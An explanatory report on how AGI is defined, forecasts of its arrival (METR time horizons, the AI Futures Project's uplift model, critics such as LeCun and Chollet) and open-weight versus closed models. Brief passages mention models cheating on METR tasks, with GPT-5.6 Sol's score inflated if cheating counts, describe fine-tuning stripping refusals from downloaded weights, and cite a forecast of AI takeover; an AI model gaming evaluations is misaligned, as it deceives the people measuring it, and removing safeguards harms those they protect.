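# How close artificial general intelligence is, and whether open or closed AI models will prevail

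## What counts as general AI, and what makes a model open or closed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all mental work. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about when it will come, and a few people think it is already here. They also disagree about who should hold the strongest AI systems, known as frontier models. Some developers keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish theirs for anyone to download. The two disputes are connected because how soon anyone could run a general AI depends on both when the first one is built and how long downloadable models take to match it. People use terms loosely in both disputes, especially "AGI".

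### Three definitions of AGI

Todd (2026), in *Do we already have AGI?*, traces the term to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who introduced it around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI such as a chess program. Since then people have run two ideas together, as Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out: how many kinds of task a system can do, and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google counts generality alone, and so holds that AGI arrived with those early models. That is a coherent use of the word, but it leaves nothing to forecast. Most people want some human level of ability as well, and they then have to choose which humans, which tasks and what pass mark. (AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks has its own name,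 superintelligence.)

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most of the wage bill, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The wording doesn't exclude physical work, so bricklaying presumably counts. Todd reads the charter strictly, as requiring that an employer would prefer the AI for almost any job. On a looser reading, outperforming humans at 51% of the work could be enough.

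The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and practised forecasters, needed something tighter, because its members have to put a date on it. The organisers give their definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025, so the bar does not rise as professionals improve.
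- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will exist. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050. A footnote to the same post words the definition differently, requiring "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This wording is stricter because beating the top performer is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but it is also more lenient because it covers "the vast majority of tasks" rather than "every occupation".

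*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses no economic criteria. It measures this with the kind of tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

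A hypothetical system called Clerk does desk jobs without supervision. It costs $90 to run for each hour of human work it replaces, while the human costs $30. Clerk beats the average employee in every desk occupation, and desk work makes up 60% of the wage bill in the country where it is sold. It beats the 90th-percentile accountant or programmer at 95% of their tasks. But it remembers nothing from one day to the next, and in psychotherapy, where much of the work depends on remembering the patient, it beats the 90th-percentile professional at only 70% of tasks. On the ability tests, it gets full marks for everything except memory storage, where it gets zero. A year later, its maker adds a working long-term memory. Clerk now beats the 90th-percentile professional at more than 90% of tasks in every desk occupation, including psychotherapy, but its running cost rises to $200 per hour of human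 work replaced.

| Definition | Clerk without memory, $90 | Clerk with memory, $200 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Passes, if "most" means over half the wage bill | Passes on the same reading |
| LEAP | Fails: 70% of tasks in one occupation | Fails: nearly seven times the human cost |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fails: 90% | Passes: 100% |

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate cases like the forgetful Clerk. They warn about a system that scores 90% in total but has no memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia, and they advise people to publish the whole profile along with the total. The $200 Clerk fails LEAP's definition on price alone. If engineers got the cost down to $150, Clerk would become AGI on all three definitions with no change in its abilities. If the company then shipped it to a country where desk work makes up 40% of the wage bill, it would stop being AGI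 under the charter, at least on the reading in the table. A system can also pass the ability tests and fail the other two definitions. One that was exactly as able as a well-educated adult in all ten areas would score 100% but do tax work worse than any competent tax accountant. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this because they set out to measure human-level AI, not what they call "economy-level" AI.

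OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 started an argument over whether AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two Australian academics objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that OpenAI's charter uses an odd threshold for intelligence, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant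 marketing term".

More evidence would not have settled this disagreement. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not support it, and the economic family could not be applied without data on how far AI was replacing labour. This is one author's scoring and nobody else has repeated it, but the Clerk example makes the result easy to believe. Two forecasters who define AGI differently could agree about every machine that will be built in the next twenty years and still give very different dates for AGI.

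### What training produces

"Open" is easier to pin down, once it is clear what a developer has to give away. A language model is, in effect, a very long piece of arithmetic. Text goes in as numbers, the model multiplies and adds them through many layers, and out comes a probability for each possible next word. The multipliers are the model's weights. They start out random. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually came next, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. Then it adjusts them all by a small step:

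new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

After enough text, the weights encode grammar, facts and ways of reasoning, though nobody can simply read these off the numbers.

The product of all that computing is a file. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI), has 744 billion weights, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a column on AI infrastructure. At one byte per weight, that comes to 744 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model if they also have the expensive specialised chips that a model of this size needs.

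### Closed, open-weight and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to it through a paid interface (an API). They cannot inspect the weights, run the model offline or keep using it after the developer retires it. When Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models from its API in 2026, every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working.

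An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on their own machines, keep confidential data on site, alter the model, or pay any of several hosting companies to run it. They usually do not get the training data or training code, so they cannot check which books the model was trained on, audit the data for bias, or rebuild the model from scratch.

Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but open-source AI is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, requires the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer assembled it. The aim is to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes one use of the extra material. Researchers added new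 information to the training data of Olmo, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2, and watched the model memorise and forget it. Nobody outside the developer could do that with the weights alone. However, the Initiative is campaigning for its own standard, and the weights are enough for most businesses, which only want to run and adapt a model.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. Many carry standard licences that permit almost any use, while Meta's Llama models have a custom one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) rejects the simple split between open and closed, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also treats openness as a spectrum. That description is accurate, but for safety and control, whether the weights have been released matters far more than any other point on the spectrum.

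### Fine-tuning, distillation and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of an existing model. It uses the same arithmetic as the original training but far fewer examples. A hospital might use a few thousand of its own discharge letters. A popular shortcut called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to use alongside them, which can take hours on a single high-end chip. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own servers and can refuse a job.

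Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The developer does not need access to the strong model's weights, so a rival can distil a closed model through ordinary paid accounts. The closed model's owner can do little except watch for suspicious traffic and close the accounts. The distilled model only approximates the original, and it tends to be best at the kinds of questions the developer asked.

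Safeguards are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to refuse requests such as one for help with a nerve agent. Other safeguards operate outside the model. On a closed service, a request typically goes through an input filter, then the model, then an output filter. The company can also keep logs, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts. If someone finds a prompt that gets past these safeguards (a "jailbreak"), the company can change the filter for every user at once or take the model offline.

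Almost none of these safeguards remain once someone downloads the model. A filter is a separate program, which the user can leave off. The developer receives no logs. The trained refusals are in the weights, so they come with the model, but fine-tuning can remove them, and anyone who does this can post the altered model for others to use. Tse and colleagues add that even fine-tuning for innocent purposes sometimes weakens refusals. The developer also cannot recall the file. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because the owner of a closed model can open it later but cannot then reverse the decision. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which itself publishes open-weight models.

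The contrast has limits. Developers of closed models see requests and answers, but they know little about what customers do with the answers. A company that hosts an open-weight model can filter and monitor its customers' use, though they can go elsewhere. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware and skill that Tse and colleagues judge the risk of misuse at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

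### Releases from GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but published only a small version because it was concerned that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full weights in November. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry misplaced in retrospect, but credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", releasing each level of capability in turn so that society has time to adjust. OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

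Meta, by contrast, offered the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted the files online, and Meta had no way to get them back. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed commercial use under certain conditions.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes R1 as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published smaller models distilled from R1. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Meta, by contrast, launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, when Epoch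 AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

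## The case that general AI is a few years away

People who expect AGI within a few years argue mainly from trends. AI systems have improved fast, their developers understand fairly well why, and the sources of that improvement are not yet exhausted. AI also does a growing part of the research that produces better AI. If that part keeps growing, progress should speed up, and a gap that would take decades to close at the old pace could close in a few years. The argument can hold even if today's systems are not general, but the trends must continue for a while and must measure something close to general ability. Critics mostly doubt the second condition.

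### What keeps improving

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, models learn to predict text. Developers use more chips and more text for each generation, and larger models trained for longer predict text better. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make whatever worked more likely next time. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits both stages. Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, and when Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities, it found one mainly on measures of programming and mathematics.

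Developers can also spend more computing power when a model runs. The model can reason at length before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. The companies do this on a scale that customers can't match. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that they internally use something like 10,000 times the computing power of an ordinary user.

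Better agent software can also greatly improve a model's results without changing its weights. This software gives the model files and error messages, carries out its commands and keeps track of what it has done. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports an extreme case. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, the test's organisers recorded 62.7% for Astra with their standard software and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider.

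Some of this growth may be a one-off. A company can increase its reinforcement learning tenfold without buying many chips if that training uses 1% of its computing, but not if it already uses half. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicts for this reason that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027. Even so, its author's median estimate was that AGI was three years away.

### How METR measures time horizons

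The trend people cite most comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. It tracks a model's 50% time horizon, a measure METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

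probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 10-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 10 hours.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Models also don't have a 50% chance of success on every task near their horizon. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

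| Model | METR result published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or over 270 if cheating counts as success |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. By the November update the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the old pace and tenfold at the new one. A working year has about 50 weeks, so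 the horizon must double about 5.6 times to go from a week to a year. AI would reach year-long tasks in 20 months at the new pace, around the middle of 2028, but would need more than three years at the old one.

### Objections to the trend

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR itself says most jobs are not like them. The tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas real work involves other people, background knowledge and results that no program can judge. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

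A believer in short timelines can reply that the current length of AI time horizons matters much less than how fast they grow. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal research work, and 41 times Google's. If horizons on real work always lag by a factor of 33, they are five doublings behind, or 18 months at the current pace, so someone could accept the whole gap and still expect AGI around 2030. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implies. If that continues, the lag will grow every month and the reply will fail. A few months of data from one company is limited evidence, but I think growth on real work is the most important measure to track.

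Tests of judgment give the critics more support. METR's November update included open-ended tasks as well as long ones, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. None of the new AI evaluations that models designed were useful, according to METR's staff, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models that lead its capability index.

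Another objection is that METR has had too few long tasks to measure the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Until the November update, METR described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating.

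These problems affect the horizons more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

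It is also unclear which horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. For AI, tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth less impressive. It affects the recent growth less, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. But the curve doesn't show at what horizon a company could do without its engineers, so forecasters have had to guess. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month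 doubling time he was using, that change alone brought his date forward by about six months.

### The AI Futures Project's uplift model

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The group's members forecast when AI will reach a milestone on the way to AGI called the Automated Coder. This is AI good enough that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were dissatisfied with time horizons, so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they turned to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

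Their simple model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing. Someone who works at 1.5x gets half a person's extra output from AI, and someone at 2x gets a whole person's. The time until an Automated Coder is then

months = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would exist when uplift reached 20x. Uplift minus one would therefore have to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

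Now suppose uplift is only 1.2x, and uplift minus one doubles every eight months. It has to rise from 0.2 to 19, a factor of 95, which takes 6.57 doublings, or 53 months. That moves the date to about January 2031. The table varies the inputs separately.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
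| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 20x | 53 | January 2031 |

The forecast depends mainly on how much AI helps engineers today, which is still not known. The uplift needed has little effect, though it sounds like the most speculative input. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast.

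Estimates of how much AI increases productivity conflict. A METR study of developers found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. Anthropic's survey of its own staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding should be higher. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing all of these.

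Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work deserve little trust. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the survey's small sample, its framing, and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores quality.

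The five-month doubling time also rests largely on Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens it to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, partly out of deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. The group defends the surveys by arguing that a constant bias, such as staff always reporting three times the true gain, would distort the level of uplift but not the doubling time. This defence is less convincing because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean.

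### Three anchors that agree

The group's full model has three ways to set how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. One extrapolates METR's time horizons to a chosen length, and another uses coding uplift. The third uses the leading AI company's revenue, on the theory that customers will pay enormous sums for a system that can replace engineers. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The group extrapolates that relation to the revenue it would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder.

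Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing a company devotes to customers. Its growth rate is also hard to estimate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the combined growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Part of that rise occurred because Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI and became a larger share of the total. AI Futures expected growth at the leading company to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

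All three anchors gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. That seems to me too generous.

The same person chose the inputs for all three, including the one-year horizon, and the authors admit that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his own dates later to allow for mistakes in the model, because the previous model's dates had been too early. Brendan Halstead, another co-author, lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

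### From automated coding to AGI

An Automated Coder might still be poor at science or useless for legal work. The argument that AGI would follow soon after it is that AI would speed up AI research. Once AI does the coding, a lab can build and run experiments much faster, but its supply of chips limits how many it can run. Further speed then has to come from choosing better experiments and interpreting the results well, a skill the forecasters call research taste. As models improve at this too, the lab makes more progress with each chip and trains better models, which have better research taste in turn.

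The group's next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The milestone after that is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AGI only has to match skilled people, so it should arrive somewhat earlier than Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

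How long these steps take depends on bottlenecks. In August the authors added one they had left out, which is that a lab has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. This change made very fast progress less likely. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead also required at least six months between automated coding and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, to allow for unforeseen delays. The model ignores the possibility that AI could speed up progress by improving the design and manufacture of chips.

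The evidence on models' research taste, their judgment about what to try, is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but the tasks had checkable answers. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and designing evaluations is fairly typical of AI researchers' work. If taste on checkable problems carries over to the rest of research, the steps after automated coding could take little time. Otherwise, labs could have excellent automated programmers for years while people still decide what to try.

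### METR's findings at Anthropic

Until late 2026 most evidence for the feedback loop was indirect. Then METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR judged Anthropic to be improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

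The public part of the evidence is a benchmark score, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check most of the stronger part of the case.

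The finding led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast dates within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted it as evidence that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a larger effect than making engineers 1.7 times as fast, because progress also depends on chips, and faster engineers do not increase the supply of chips. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the probability of such an acceleration by November 2026 had been below 4%.

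Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Press reports still repeat his long-outdated forecast of 2034. When the group kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median fell to February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

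There are reasons to discount these dates. The METR assessment influenced them most, so its uncertainty carries over to them, and an acceleration of 1.4 would be much less startling than one of 1.9. The group could not establish why its model had missed the change, yet it used the same model, filtered to fit, for the earliest of the new dates. The group's scenario had also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. Still, the simple extrapolations, which do not depend on the full model, give much the same period.

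### Dates from company leaders

The heads of the leading AI companies have been saying for some time that AGI will arrive this decade. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, opened by noting that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all predicted it within five years, or by spring 2030. Amodei had said that January that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027.

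OpenAI had earlier predicted AGI, and at Astra's launch it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, Franzen reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, but EconoTimes notes that the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of such work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a narrower claim, describing Astra as the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

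All these companies sell AI and need huge sums to build it, and investors pay more for a company that is about to build AGI. Their leaders also see unreleased models and internal data that nobody else sees. It is hard to tell how much each of these influences their forecasts, but Anthropic offers one small test. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR later read. The company's central estimate there was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public statement was, if anything, more modest than the private one. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, which is an unusual way to promote a product, although it also suggests that the product is powerful.

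Some people who don't sell frontier models predict similar dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months.

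## The case that general AI is decades away or will come gradually

In surveys, AI researchers and experienced forecasters give median dates for AGI around the middle of the century, some twenty years later than company leaders do. Three independent arguments, which people often conflate, support a slower course. Some critics think current methods lack something essential, so AGI requires a discovery nobody has made yet. Others expect AI to become very capable but think companies, hospitals and governments will take decades to make full use of it, which would delay the effects of AGI more than AGI itself. A third group doubts that AI can speed up all of research, because judgement, data and physical experiments will hold back the rest.

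### What current methods might lack

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are a dead end. He says they lack a world model, a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A machine with one can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. In April 2026 he called today's systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

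LeCun supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 sets out in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The largest language models train on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words), which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

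16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So a small child has taken in as much raw data through sight as a model gets from text that would take a person thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a textbook contains much less repetition, and children born blind still learn to reason. The conclusion also applies only to training on text, and developers now train models on images and with reinforcement learning as well.

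LeCun's better evidence is what machines still can't do. In IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he points out that teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. His explanation is that predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but badly for the physical world, where most things are not. The computer scientist Hans Moravec noticed a similar pattern in 1988. According to Hastings-Woodhouse in *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, Moravec's reason was that perception and movement evolved for far longer than abstract reasoning, which makes them harder to reproduce.

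How much this delays AGI depends on the definition. LEAP, the expert panel, counts only non-physical tasks, so a system could meet its definition without being able to load a dishwasher. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that current AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That exception matters a great deal for the short forecasts because the proposed feedback loop starts with software development. A forecaster who expects an Automated Coder in 2028 can agree with LeCun about robots.

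François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, thinks the missing ability is learning new skills quickly. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet designs puzzles that need very little knowledge, so a model cannot do well by recalling its training data. For years the results supported him. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 was far larger than its predecessors but scored only about 10% on the first version of his test, where people score above 95%.

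Some of his earlier claims have not held up. In 2024 he said OpenAI had set AGI back "by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's focus on language models. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the same test, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. In a post quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

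The foundation launched a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out how each one works and what counts as winning. People solved all of them, while the best AI scored 0.26%, according to ARC Prize (2026). Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported.

The improvement took less than six months. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored the 62.7% and 99.9% mentioned earlier, and it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The standard test software lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the software behind the higher score also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July with an older model,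 GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the apparent lack of ability was therefore due to missing memory, which engineers could supply without retraining the model.

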